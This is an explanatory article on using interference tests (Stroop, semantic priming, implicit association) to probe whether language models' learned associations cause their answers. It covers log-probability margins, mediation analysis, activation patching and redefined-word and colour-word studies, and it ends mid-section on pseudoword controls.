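# Testing whether a language model's learned associations cause its answers: priming, Stroop and other interference tests

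## What interference tests measure and what a causal claim requires

An interference test detects an association by adding something irrelevant to a task and checking whether performance gets worse. If people take longer to name blue ink when the ink spells "red", they must have read the word, although the task did not require it. Psychologists have used this reasoning since the 1930s to study habits that people cannot easily suppress.

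Researchers now give similar tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from large amounts of text which words tend to go together, and some of those links become unhelpful later. For example, a contract may define "day" to mean a working day, and a model reading it must follow that definition even though most of its training text used the word differently. An interference test can measure how much the ordinary meaning still affects the answer. It is harder to show that the effect comes from a *learned association*, a link acquired in training by which one item makes another more probable. A model's output also changes with word length, layout and phrasing, for reasons that may have nothing to do with any such link.

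### Three tests from psychology

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions* (1935), Stroop asked 100 students to name the colours on sheets of 100 items as fast as they could. Some sheets held solid squares, and others held colour words printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, where the correct answer was "blue". The students averaged 63.3 seconds for the squares and 110.3 seconds for the words, 74 percent longer. When 70 students instead read the words aloud and ignored the ink, they took only 2.3 seconds longer per 100 words with conflicting colours than with black print, which was not a reliable difference.

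Psychologists now call the words in conflicting ink the *incongruent* condition. The squares are a *neutral* condition, with no competing association. Many later versions add a *congruent* condition, such as "blue" in blue ink, where the irrelevant word agrees with the required answer. In *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect*, MacLeod (1991) corrected some common errors about the study, pointing out that Stroop had no congruent condition and timed whole sheets rather than single words. MacLeod repeated the colour-naming experiment with 40 people and got nearly the same times, 59.8 and 102.3 seconds.

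An irrelevant association can also speed up an answer. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed high school students two strings of letters at once and asked them to press a "yes" key if both were real words. The students took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs, such as BREAD and BUTTER, and 940 for unassociated pairs, such as NURSE and BUTTER, although nobody had asked them whether the words belonged together. This effect is called *semantic priming*. In most later versions, the first word, called the *prime*, appears before the test item instead of with it. Meyer and Schvaneveldt warned that their result did not prove that people had retrieved the meanings of the words. If memory stores associated words close together, the second word might just be quicker to reach.

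The third procedure, the implicit association test, puts two sorting tasks on the same pair of keys. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) describes a version taken by 32 students. They used a left and a right key to sort flower names from insect names, and then to sort pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Next the two tasks alternated, so that flowers and pleasant words shared, for example, the left key. The students then practised the flower and insect task with the keys swapped, and repeated the combined task with insects and pleasant words on one key. When the word "tulip" appears in either combined task, the person presses the key for flowers. The two tasks differ only in which key that is and whether it is also the key for pleasant or unpleasant words.

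The score is the average time in the awkward combination minus the average time in the easy one. For flowers and insects, it was 166.8 milliseconds. Most of this difference came from people slowing down in the awkward combination, since they did the easy one about as fast as either task alone. The order of the two combinations also affected the score. Across this contrast and a second one, between musical instruments and weapons, the score averaged 223 milliseconds when the easy combination came first and 129 when it came second. Such a large effect of order is a reason not to read the score as a direct measure of how strong an association is.

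### What a language model computes

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens so far. To write an answer, it selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

Two sets of numbers produce those probabilities. Training adjusts the *weights*, which normally stay fixed while the model answers. The model computes the *activations* for each input, at each layer and token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, the transformer, as a series of layers that each add something to a shared store of activations. Some parts of a layer move information between token positions, while others transform the information at a single position. A learned association is stored in the weights whatever the prompt,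 but it can affect an answer only through the activations that the prompt produces.

A model does roughly the same amount of computation for an easy next token as for a hard one, so its reaction time is of little use. Researchers look at probabilities instead. They choose a *target*, the answer that the task requires, and a *distractor*, the competing answer that the association favours, and compute the *log-probability margin*:

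margin = log P(target) − log P(distractor)

With natural logarithms, the margin is in nats. A margin of 0 means the two answers are equally probable, and a margin of +1 means the target is about 2.7 times as probable as the distractor. Interference is the margin in the neutral condition minus the margin in the incongruent condition.

The margin can fall a long way without changing the answer. In one example from Wang's *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026), the margin of the target "forest" over the distractor "hospital" was about +8.0 when the prompt redefined "doctor" as "forest", against +16.8 when it redefined the bland word "class" instead. The target was roughly 3,000 times as probable as the distractor in the first case and roughly 19 million times in the second. A test that counted only right and wrong answers would have missed this large interference. Conversely, a tiny drop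 from +0.2 to −0.2 puts the distractor ahead. If the model then gives the distractor as its answer, the error is an *intrusion*. A positive margin does not guarantee a correct answer, because a third word may be more probable than both.

### Why random assignment is not enough

Suppose that a conflicting word in the prompt does lower the margin. A researcher might want to conclude any of the following:

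1. Changing the word in the prompt changed the output.
2. An association that the model learned in training carried this effect.
3. Particular activations, at layers and positions that one can name, transmitted it.

Random assignment is enough for the first claim. If a researcher randomly assigns the conflicting word to some test items and the neutral word to the rest, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a reliable difference in the average margin must come from the change of word. With a model, the researcher can do better by running both versions of every item, since a fresh run isn't affected by the previous one.

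The other claims are about how the effect comes about, and here random assignment falls short. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, set out the problem in terms of a *mediator*, an internal state through which a cause produces its effect. Write Y(t, m) for the outcome when the treatment is t and the mediator has the value m. Let t be 1 for the conflicting word and 0 for the neutral word, and let M(1) and M(0) be the states that the two words produce. Then:

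total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

indirect effect, through the mediator = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

direct effect, by every other route = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Both contain Y(1, M(0)), the outcome with the conflicting word in the prompt but the internal state that the neutral word would have produced. No ordinary trial yields that combination, so a total drop of 2 nats could be 2 through the mediator and 0 by other routes, or 0 and 2, or even 3 and −1. Imai and colleagues prove that when the mediator and the outcome each take only two values, randomising only the treatment cannot establish whether the average indirect effect is positive or negative.

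In a language model, activations are mediators in this sense because they change when the prompt changes. The learned association, however, is in the weights, which are the same for every prompt, so changing the prompt does not vary it. A model that had never linked "doctor" with "hospital" might show the same drop if the conflicting words in a test happened to be rarer than the neutral ones or were split into more tokens. To support the second claim, a researcher needs a comparison in which the association itself differs.

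### Evidence that a learned association is responsible

A causal claim first requires a matched control. Meyer and Schvaneveldt made their unassociated pairs by shuffling the second words of the associated ones, so BUTTER appeared in both sets and no difference in word length or familiarity could explain the 85 milliseconds. Stroop's squares were a looser match because they weren't words. In a 1964 experiment by George Klein, described in MacLeod's *The Stroop Effect*, even unpronounceable strings such as "hjh" slowed colour naming by a small but reliable amount, so some of the 47 seconds that Stroop measured probably came from the mere presence of letters. A good neutral prompt for a model replaces only the word that has the unwanted association and keeps the target, the distractor, the rest of the sentence and, if possible, the number of tokens.

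Klein also varied how closely the irrelevant word was tied to colour. Interference was greatest for the names of the other ink colours on the card. It fell by half for colour words that were not among the inks, and fell further for words like "lemon" and "sky", then common unrelated words, rare words and finally nonsense strings. The counterpart in a model is *prior strength*, how much the model favours the distractor over the target when no conflicting instruction is present. If an association causes the interference, items with greater prior strength should show more of it. A gradient is more convincing than a single contrast because a rival explanation would have to predict the same ordering. But it is still a correlation across items. Strongly associated words may also be common words, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers measured.

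The best evidence for the second claim comes from changing the association. MacLeod recounts a study that he and Kevin Dunbar published in 1988, in which people practised calling unfamiliar white shapes by colour names over several days. The experimenters then printed the shapes in conflicting colours, such as the shape called "red" in blue. The more people practised, the more the shapes interfered with naming the ink. The experimenters knew which association was responsible because they had created it. Stroop had tried something similar in his third experiment, in which 32 students spent eight days naming ink colours. Their time to read words in conflicting ink rose from 19.4 seconds to 34.8, but fell to 22.0 by the next test.

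A researcher can do the same to a model by training it further on text that links two items and measuring interference before and after. Any extra training may disturb a model in other ways, so a second copy should get an equal amount of training on unrelated text. The quantity of interest is a difference between differences:

(neutral margin − incongruent margin, in the model with the new association) − (neutral margin − incongruent margin, in the copy without it)

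If this is close to zero, the new association added nothing to the prompt's effect. If it is clearly positive, the association contributed, but the result does not show where in the model it did so.

### Evidence about activations

To test the third claim, the researcher has to intervene inside the model. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) describes the general method, which is to run the model on an input, force one internal state to take a different value, and measure how much the output changes. In *activation patching*, the new value comes from another run. Copying activations from the neutral run into the incongruent one gives an outcome of the form Y(1, M(0)), which no ordinary trial provides. This is an advantage over experiments on people, because nobody can copy a person's mental state from one occasion to another.

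Imai and colleagues' designs assume that manipulating the mediator affects the outcome only through the mediator. A patch may violate this assumption by creating a mixture of activations that the model would never produce by itself. A null result can also mislead, because a component may matter even if removing it has little effect. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, discuss what happens when two components do the same job, so that removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one.

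A successful patch does not establish the second claim either. In layers close to the input, the activations at the position of the changed word represent little more than the word itself. Copying them from the neutral run is almost the same as putting the neutral word back into the prompt, and the margin recovers for that reason. To show that a learned association acts through certain activations, a researcher needs evidence from both changing the association and intervening on the activations.

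Researchers can look for the association directly in the model's activations, usually with a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from them. If a probe could recover "hospital" from the activations at the word "doctor", that would show that the model *encodes* the association in that prompt, but not whether it *uses* the association to choose an answer.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed that a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model does not need for its predictions. They studied BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words. A probe of BERT's final activations was 85 percent accurate at identifying whether a word began a phrase, against 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. To delete this information, the researchers trained a linear classifier to find it, removed the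 directions in the activations that the classifier relied on, and repeated the process until no new classifier did better than guessing. The deletion did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. But deleting information about word class (noun, verb and so on) lowered accuracy from 94.1 to 61.9 percent. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered it only to 89.7 percent, so most of the drop depended on which directions they removed.

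Those figures are for text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, which is closer to how BERT was trained, deleting the information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 percent, a slightly larger drop than random deletion caused. Apparently the same information can have no effect on accuracy in one setting and a small effect in another, so a test of whether a model uses information has to run on the task that the claim is about.

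## Building a matched test with redefined words

The "doctor" and "forest" example comes from an interference test that Wang built for language models. Each item has a familiar word ("doctor"), a target ("forest") and a distractor ("hospital"). The prompt gives the familiar word a new meaning and then asks about it.

### The two prompts

In one version of the test, the incongruent prompt begins, "A glossary for this document defines 'doctor' as 'forest'." Instructions follow to use only this glossary and to name a word related to "doctor". The neutral prompt replaces "doctor" with a bland word such as "class" in both the definition and the question. Everything else stays the same, including the two answers whose probabilities Wang compares.

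Both prompts use the same pair of answers because some words are more probable than others in almost any context. If "hospital" has such an advantage over "forest", the advantage affects the margin in both prompts and should mostly cancel when the researcher subtracts one margin from the other. It would not cancel if the neutral prompt used a different pair.

Using the same answer words in both conditions also helps control for copying, since models tend to repeat words that are already in the prompt. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, saw this in a test with 870 ordered pairs of words. They told the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then gave it an unfinished sentence that would naturally end in "mouse". The instruction raised the average probability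 of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) from 0 to 59 percent and cut that of the natural ending ("mouse") from 18 to 2 percent. But the redefined word also became more likely in sentences where the new definition gave no reason to use it, which Goworek and Dubossarsky attribute to its mere presence in the prompt. Wang's prompts name "forest" in both conditions and "hospital" in neither, so "forest" gets a similar boost each time. This probably helps explain why "forest" is so far ahead even in the incongruent prompt.

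### Choosing the neutral words

A neutral item should be a bland word, not a shape like Stroop's squares. In coloured-word tests, people can respond more slowly even to a congruent word than to a neutral stimulus that is not a word. *Onset complexity and task conflict in the Stroop task*, by Parris, Hasshim and colleagues, calls this effect negative facilitation. Replacing "doctor" with a row of symbols would cause a similar problem in a prompt, because the difference between the two margins would then include the model's response to a strange sentence.

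For each item, Wang prepared a pool of six to eight weakly associated words. Some pools contained words like "thing", "object" and "label". Where those would have fitted the context too well, Wang used words like "class", "field" and "record". The neutral margin is the average over six words, which dilutes the effect of any one word's associations. For instance, "class" alone would be a poor choice for the item that defines "teacher" as "ocean", because the distractor there is "school". In the "doctor" example, averaging made little difference, as the margin was +16.78 with "class" and +16.64 on average.

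Averaging does not remove a difference that all the bland words share. Contracts and software manuals often give special meanings to words like "item", "field" and "record", but rarely to "doctor", so a model may follow a new definition of "field" more readily, whatever the distractor is. A stricter control would define a second familiar word, such as "teacher", as "forest" and still compare "forest" with "hospital". "Teacher" also names a profession and has strong associations, but its link to "hospital" is weaker. If the margin were still lower for "doctor" than for "teacher", the blandness of the control could not be the reason.

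Invented words are another possible control. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, wrote artificial vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group. Some terms were common words with new meanings, some were invented, and some kept their usual meanings. They then asked multiple-choice questions about the terms without giving the definitions. OpenAI's GPT-6-astra got 36.5 percent of the questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 12.7 percent for invented words and 4.2 percent for words with their usual meanings. DeepSeek V4 Flash made more errors, but in the same order (44.2, 25.3 and 14.8 percent).

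This result suggests that a familiar meaning causes errors beyond those that come from not knowing a term. Rarity cannot explain the pattern, since the invented words were the rarest. The effect is not strictly interference, however, because the prompt contained no definition for the old meaning to compete with.

### Kinds of definition and prompt formats

Wang's 176 items fall into four families:

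- **Antonyms (80 items):** "small" means "big", with "tiny" as the distractor.
- **Arbitrary meanings (36 items):** "doctor" means "forest", or "apple" means "river" with "fruit" as the distractor.
- **Words and names with several senses (30 items):** "jaguar" means "car", with "animal" as the distractor.
- **Technical definitions (30 items):** "thread" means "process", with "sewing" as the distractor.

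The technical items use real meanings, such as "thread" for a kind of process in software documentation. If all the meanings were arbitrary, the results could be explained as a reaction to nonsense. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) studies similar conflicts in formal reasoning, where a prompt redefines a logical operator and the model goes back to the standard meaning.

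The antonym prompts ask for "a synonym of" the familiar word, while the other families' prompts ask for "a word related to" it. Wang did not intend to test this change in wording, but it could explain any difference in results between antonyms and the rest. The looser wording also allows good answers that are not counted in the margin. For example, if "doctor" means "forest", then "trees" is a good related word, perhaps a better one than "forest".

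Every item appears in four formats: a rule in a game, a glossary entry, a term in a technical document, and a definition that applies to one passage only. This gives 704 prompts of each kind per model, not counting the extra neutral words. The formats vary because small changes of wording can have very large effects. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", keeping the statements the same and varying only the wording of the question that followed. Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised capital in 0 percent of cases when the question had a plain question-and-answer layout, and in 95 percent when the model had to complete a sentence that began with "Of course". A researcher who had used only one of these formats could have concluded that the model always follows the prompt or that it almost never does.

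### The interference score

The interference score for each item and format is the neutral margin, averaged over the six bland words, minus the incongruent margin. For the "doctor" item in the glossary format, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, had an average neutral margin of +16.64 nats and an incongruent margin of +8.03 nats. Its interference score was 16.64 − 8.03 = 8.61 nats.

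Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the margin gives the odds. Putting "doctor" in the prompt cut the odds in favour of "forest" over "hospital" from about 17 million to 1 to about 3,000 to 1, a factor of about 5,500. Since the probability of "forest" can't exceed 1, that of "hospital" was still at most about 1 in 3,000. Someone using the model normally would almost never see the distractor as an answer.

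A large score does not necessarily mean a practical problem, because on a logarithmic scale a change from one in a million to one in a thousand counts as much as a change from one in a thousand to near certainty. The score is useful for detecting an association, but the risk of a wrong answer depends on how close the incongruent margin is to zero.

The score also combines two changes, which a researcher can separate:

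interference = (fall in the log-probability of the target) + (rise in the log-probability of the distractor)

Both are changes from the neutral to the incongruent prompt. If "hospital" becomes more probable and "forest" stays the same, the old association is a natural explanation. If "forest" becomes less probable and "hospital" stays the same, the model may have had trouble with an odd definition. Either pattern could give a score of 8.61, so reporting both parts is useful. Wang looks at the two answers separately in the patching experiments but combines them in the behavioural results.

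### Margin or accuracy

Accuracy is easier to understand than a margin and measures what users care about, but it becomes uninformative when a model makes almost no errors. Wu and Xiao gave three models 1,244 human-written items in which the prompt stated a new meaning for a word. GPT-6-astra followed the new meaning on 99.8 percent of them, which leaves only two or three errors, too few to tell which associations are hardest to override. GPT-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, followed it on 95.0 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash followed it on only 63.0 percent, so for that model accuracy would still separate easy items from hard ones.

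Margins can reveal differences between items even when the model gets all of them right. However, calculating them requires the probabilities of particular words, which in practice limits the method to *open-weight* models, whose developers have published the weights. Researchers can therefore measure small amounts of interference in models like Gemma, but for many of the strongest models they have to count errors.

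A margin can also differ from what a model would write. Fouilhé and colleagues classified answers in two ways. They compared the log-probabilities of the memorised answer and the answer in the prompt, and they let the model generate up to ten tokens and searched the text for either answer. The two methods' measures of how often the memorised answer won had a correlation of about 0.98. For the answer in the prompt, the correlation was only about 0.73, mainly because the models sometimes generated a third answer, which a comparison of two candidates cannot detect. In a redefinition test, "trees" would be such an answer, so it is best to report the margin together with the share of generated answers that match the target, the distractor or neither. Wang acknowledges that the margins do not show how interference would appear in free text.

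### Word frequency and tokens

Fixed answers remove the effect of word frequency only if frequency has the same effect in both prompts, which may not be true. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that models rely less on overall word frequency as the context becomes more informative about the next token. If a strange definition of "doctor" leaves a model less certain than a definition of "class", frequency may boost the more common answer more in the incongruent prompt. Wang's data are consistent with some leftover frequency effect. After adjustment for other factors, interference differed by 0.65 nats for each tenfold difference in frequency between the two answers. Researchers should therefore match targets and distractors for frequency where possible, and adjust for any remaining difference.

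*Tokenization*, the way a model splits text into tokens, can also affect the result. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. One remedy is to divide each total by the number of tokens, but this can reverse the sign of the measured interference. Suppose that the incongruent prompt raises the log-probability of a one-token target by 2 nats and that of a two-token distractor by 3. Interference, calculated as the distractor's increase minus the target's, is 3 − 2 = 1 nat using the totals, but 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 nats per token.

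Wang chose single-token answers whenever possible and used summed scores, which translate directly into odds, as the main measure. The choice made little difference to the overall results. Of 44 combinations of model and item family, only one changed sign when scored per token instead. Mistral-7B-Instruct on antonyms went from +0.34 to −0.59, and this result is too unreliable to interpret because its sign depends on the scoring method.

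Capital letters and spaces matter too, since "mouse" and "Mouse", each with or without a space before it, can all be different tokens. Goworek and Dubossarsky added up the first-token probabilities of these four forms. Otherwise, a prompt that only made a capital letter more likely would seem to have made the word less likely.

### How much interference Wang found

Wang tested six open-weight models with 1 to 9 billion weights. Five came in two versions, a *base* version trained only to continue text and an *instruction-tuned* version trained further to follow requests, which makes 11 model settings. Average interference was positive in every one. It ranged from 1.31 nats in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 2.71 in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the familiar word typically cut the target's odds by a factor of 4 to 15. The "doctor" example is unusually strong, since the average for the same model,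 Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, was 2.56 nats.

Interference did not occur on every item. The share of scores above zero ran from 61 percent in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to 95 percent in OLMo-1B, the smallest model. There were also clear differences between the families:

| Family | Average interference (nats) | 95% interval | Scores above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary meanings | 3.97 | 3.79 to 4.15 | 92% |
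| Several senses | 2.66 | 2.49 to 2.84 | 86% |
| Technical definitions | 2.54 | 2.37 to 2.73 | 84% |
| Antonyms | 1.16 | 1.06 to 1.26 | 70% |

Antonyms produced the least interference, which is a little surprising because they are the closest match to Stroop's colour words, with the target and the distractor belonging to the same small set of meanings. In Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, the average for antonyms was negative (−0.63). One possible reason is that the antonym prompts used a different question. Another is that "big" is itself a strong associate of "small", so the old associations of "small" make both the target and the distractor more probable, whereas those of "doctor" don't make "forest" more probable. Wang's data cannot separate these explanations, but a simple test of the first would be to ask for "a word related to" the familiar word in the antonym prompts too.

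Averaged over the models, interference was 3.15 nats for the game rule, 2.06 for the glossary, 1.94 for the definition limited to one passage and 1.75 for the technical document. Individual models varied far more. Mistral-7B-Instruct would have shown the most interference of all 11 settings with the game rule alone, at 5.00 nats, but the second least with the glossary alone, at 0.87. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that interference exists than for any ranking of models.

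After adjustment for other factors, instruction-tuned versions showed 0.74 nats less interference than base versions, and larger models showed less than smaller ones. That trend may not hold for current models, which are far larger than any model tested and came out at least two years later.

### Measuring prior strength from the model

To check whether stronger associations go with more interference, a researcher has to measure the prior strength of each item. Wang removed the definition and simply asked for a word related to "doctor", using the same question wording as in the test:

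prior strength = log P("hospital") − log P("forest"), with no definition in the prompt

A given model's associations may differ from people's, which is a drawback of using human data instead. Psychologists have collected large sets of such data, called *association norms*, by giving people a cue word and recording the first words that come to mind. In *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024) gave about 12,000 cues from a human study to three models, 100 times each, and asked for three associated words. They then drew networks for the people and for each model, linking a cue to a response if the response occurred more than once. Among words that appeared in both the human network and the model's, 69 percent of the human links were missing for Mistral, 70 percent for Llama 3 and 84 percent for Haiku, a small Anthropic model.

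These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because the models' answers were much less varied than people's. Haiku produced about 15,000 different responses, compared with about 117,000 from people. A word that never appears in 100 answers may still be much more probable than an unrelated word, and log-probabilities would show this. Even so, a researcher who takes distractors from human norms will sometimes choose a word that the model hardly associates with the cue. One of Wang's items defines "Python" as "programming", with "snake" as the distractor. A model trained on a lot of code may already associate "Python" more strongly with "programming", so the definition would have little to override. Measuring the prior in each model would show this as a negative prior strength.

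Without such a measurement, a researcher can mistake a model that hasn't memorised the real answer for one that follows the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues stated a false author for a book and then asked who wrote it. Small models almost never gave the real author. But the GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models also named no authors correctly when asked without the false statement, so they had no memorised answer to suppress.

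Prior strength in this sense describes the model's output, not how often an association appeared in training. The term can cover several things. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) distinguishes how unique a fact is from how often it probably appeared in training, which the paper estimates from Wikipedia page views. The correlation between the two was almost exactly zero in a sample of 450.

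Wang's measure also mixes the link between "doctor" and "hospital" with any general preference for "hospital" over "forest". To isolate the link, one could ask the same question about a neutral word, again without a definition, and subtract:

strength of the link = (prior strength after "doctor") − (prior strength after the neutral word)

If the log-probability of "hospital" were 6 nats higher than that of "forest" after "doctor" and 2 nats higher after "class", only 4 nats would be due to "doctor". Wang used the uncorrected measure and adjusted statistically for word frequency, which partly solves the problem.

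### Does stronger prior preference predict more interference?

Wang fitted a regression to 7,744 observations, covering 176 items in four formats and 11 model settings, to estimate how interference changes with prior strength when other measured factors stay the same. Those factors included the frequency and token counts of the answers, the format, the item family, the model type and size, and whether the target already scored higher than the distractor without a definition. Each additional nat of prior strength was associated with 0.114 nats more interference (95 percent interval 0.08 to 0.15).

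The slope would be about 1 if a model completely ignored definitions of familiar words, because each extra nat of preference for "hospital" would lower the incongruent margin by a full nat. It would be 0 if a definition removed all influence of the old preference. A slope of 0.114 suggests that roughly a ninth of the old preference remains after the definition. This probably underestimates the effect of the association itself, since the slope is pulled towards zero by random error in the measure of prior strength and by any general preference for one answer that cancels out of the interference score. Prior strength varied by more than 20 nats across the data, so even a small slope adds up to about as much interference as the models showed on average.

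The slope differed between the families. It was 0.202 for arbitrary meanings, 0.185 for technical definitions and 0.150 for words with several senses. For antonyms it was 0.026, with an interval from −0.017 to 0.070, so there was no reliable relation. The overall result therefore describes only the other three families, which contain 96 of the 176 items.

The number of observations also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the same items recur in every format and model. Goworek and Dubossarsky point out a similar problem in their own data, where all 870 pairs come from 30 words. Wang repeated the analysis with several methods that account for this repetition. The slope stayed positive, but the most cautious method widened the interval to 0.01–0.21.

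Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) had found a similar pattern with factual questions in *ClashEval*. They asked models 1,294 questions, first without help and then with a document in which they had often altered the answer. They measured the strength of a model's prior by the average probability it gave to the tokens of its unaided answer. For every 10 percentage points of extra probability, the model became 1 to 4.5 points less likely to adopt the document's answer, depending on the subject. GPT-4 departed from the document more often, and its prior had more effect, when the prompt let it use its own judgement than when the prompt demanded strict adherence.

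These gradients support the idea that learned associations cause interference. If "class" were merely easier for models to redefine than "doctor", the average score would be positive, but it would not rise with prior strength.

But nobody assigned the prior strengths at random, so the relation is still a correlation across items. Perhaps "piano" is hard to redefine because it has a single, very specific meaning, and such words also tend to have strong associates such as "music". The slope could then be positive even if the link from "piano" to "music" contributed nothing. Adjusting for answer frequency and length would not rule out this explanation.

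Using several distractors for each familiar word would be a simple improvement. A researcher could define "doctor" as "forest" throughout and compare "forest" with "hospital", then with "uniform", then with "ladder". The word and its definition would stay the same, so neither could explain why interference rose with prior strength. But the distractors would still differ from one another, and their links to "doctor" would still come from ordinary training text. To assign prior strength, a researcher has to control the training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) shows that this is feasible, at least in an artificial setting, by using the training text to vary the strength of a prior over a thousandfold range.

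## Testing conflict between a word and its colour

Wang's test uses Stroop's reasoning but no colours. Other researchers have stayed closer to the original by asking models to name the colour a word is displayed in. When the word "red" is displayed in blue, the target is "blue" and the distractor is "red".

For this task, a model that accepts only text needs the colour as a written label, while a *vision-language model*, which also accepts images, can take a picture of the coloured word. A wrong answer means something different in each version, even though the two look alike.

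### Replacing the ink with a label

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tests, including Stroop's. Each Stroop item had a word and a colour label, and the model had to answer with the label. The models worked through the same sequences of items as three people from an earlier study, which had used real colours. Hou and colleagues compared the models' results with those of 521 people from that study.

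| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on congruent items | 92.6% | 97.6% |
| Correct on incongruent items | 55.5% | 92.5% |
| Gave the written word on incongruent items | 37.6% | 4.2% |

Conflict lowered accuracy by 37.1 percentage points in the models and 5.1 in people. The models got 44.5 percent of the incongruent items wrong, usually by giving the written word, so most of their errors were intrusions rather than random mistakes. All 23 model families made more intrusions than people did.

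The difference between models and people was much smaller for the nine models with at least 27 billion weights. Their rate of intrusions was 8.9 points above people's, compared with 33.4 points for all 54 models, and only four of the nine had a higher rate than people. Conflict reduced the nine models' accuracy by 4.3 points more than it reduced people's, with an interval from 3.1 points less to 14.2 points more. Nine models are too few to show whether large models differ from people on this test. Hou and colleagues also found no reliable decrease in interference with size across all 54 models.

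The 37.1 points are hard to interpret because the test has no neutral condition. A model that always gives the word gets every congruent item right, even if it has misunderstood the task. Hou and colleagues found that 51 of the 54 models did better than chance on these items, but they acknowledge that a model can do this just by reading the word. A model that can't tell which of the two words to give and picks one at random would score 100 percent on congruent items and 50 percent on incongruent ones, which is not very far from the average in the table.

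A more basic problem is that the prompt contains both the target and the distractor as words. In Stroop's experiment, the word supplied a colour name directly, but people had to find the name for the ink themselves. Here the label supplies that name too, so a model could make the error by copying the wrong word, without having learned anything about the colour red.

The reverse task, in which the model must give the word and ignore the label, would help here. If the model gives the label by mistake about as often as it gave the word before, it is mixing up the two parts of the prompt. If it makes errors only when it has to ignore the word, the word has some advantage over the label. Half the prompts should put the label first, since a model may favour an item because of its position.

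In the same study, models that were better at repeating lists of digits also tended to do better on the Stroop items, with a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.06 in people. This suggests that general ability affects how well models do on the Stroop items. Some of the weaker models may have trouble with any precise instruction of this kind.

### Showing the model a coloured word

Images avoid the copying problem, at least for the target, because the picture shows the ink colour instead of spelling it out. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, showed 108 vision-language models 84 coloured words, half congruent and half incongruent. Each question offered two answers. The models were more accurate on the congruent words, and the average difference was about nine times its standard error (t = 8.99), so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

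This statistic shows that the difference is reliable, but not how many extra errors the conflict caused. It also averages over very different models. Luo and colleagues describe three groups: models that performed at chance, models that had trouble with conflict, and models that were nearly perfect. With only two answers, a model that guesses is right half the time. If the wrong answer is always the written word, a wrong guess looks the same as an intrusion.

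GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, handled the ordinary version but not a harder one in which the answers were also coloured words. Suppose the picture shows RED in blue ink, and the choices are BLUE in red ink and RED in blue ink. The model must choose the word whose meaning matches the ink in the picture, so BLUE is correct, although the other choice looks identical to the picture. This version can reveal interference in models that make almost no errors on the standard test. However, the model must judge the picture by its ink and the answers by their meaning, and some errors may come from confusing these two rules.

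Luo and colleagues also gave the models *flanker tasks*, in which the models had to identify the middle letter or number in a row and ignore its neighbours. The effect of conflict was even more consistent in these tasks (t = 17.88 for letters and 16.85 for numbers). Conflict between two things in an image can therefore lower accuracy even when the task involves no colours and no link between a word and its meaning.

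Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, looked more closely at what causes the errors. They printed ten colour words in each of ten colours, which gave 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images. Much of their work concerns CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image and doesn't write answers. For each image, they compared ten captions of the form "The text says RED" and took the highest-scoring one as CLIP's answer. They then did the same with ten captions of the form "The text is written in red color".

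CLIP made no errors on the congruent images. On the 90 incongruent ones, it identified the word in 88 (97.8 percent) but the ink colour in only 18 (20.0 percent), where guessing would give about 9. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same type, identified every word but only 5.6 percent of the ink colours. Its ink score is below chance, as expected if the word pulled the model towards a wrong answer.

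Teker and colleagues repeated the test with CLIP on 23,338 images, nearly all of them incongruent, that varied in background, brightness and saturation. Accuracy was 99.5 percent for words and 15.9 percent for ink, so the small number of images in the original test does not explain the result. The ink hardly affected CLIP's answers about the word, much as conflicting ink hardly slowed Stroop's students when they read aloud. CLIP is therefore not just confusing the two questions, which would cause errors in both directions.

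### Pseudowords and nonsense words

CLIP may be unable to identify the colour of thin letters on a white background. Its perfect score on congruent images does not rule this out, because reading the words would have been enough to get that score. To check, Teker and colleagues replaced the colour words with *pseudowords*, word-like strings of letters such as GRIV and BLIR, and kept the font, size, position and ink the same.

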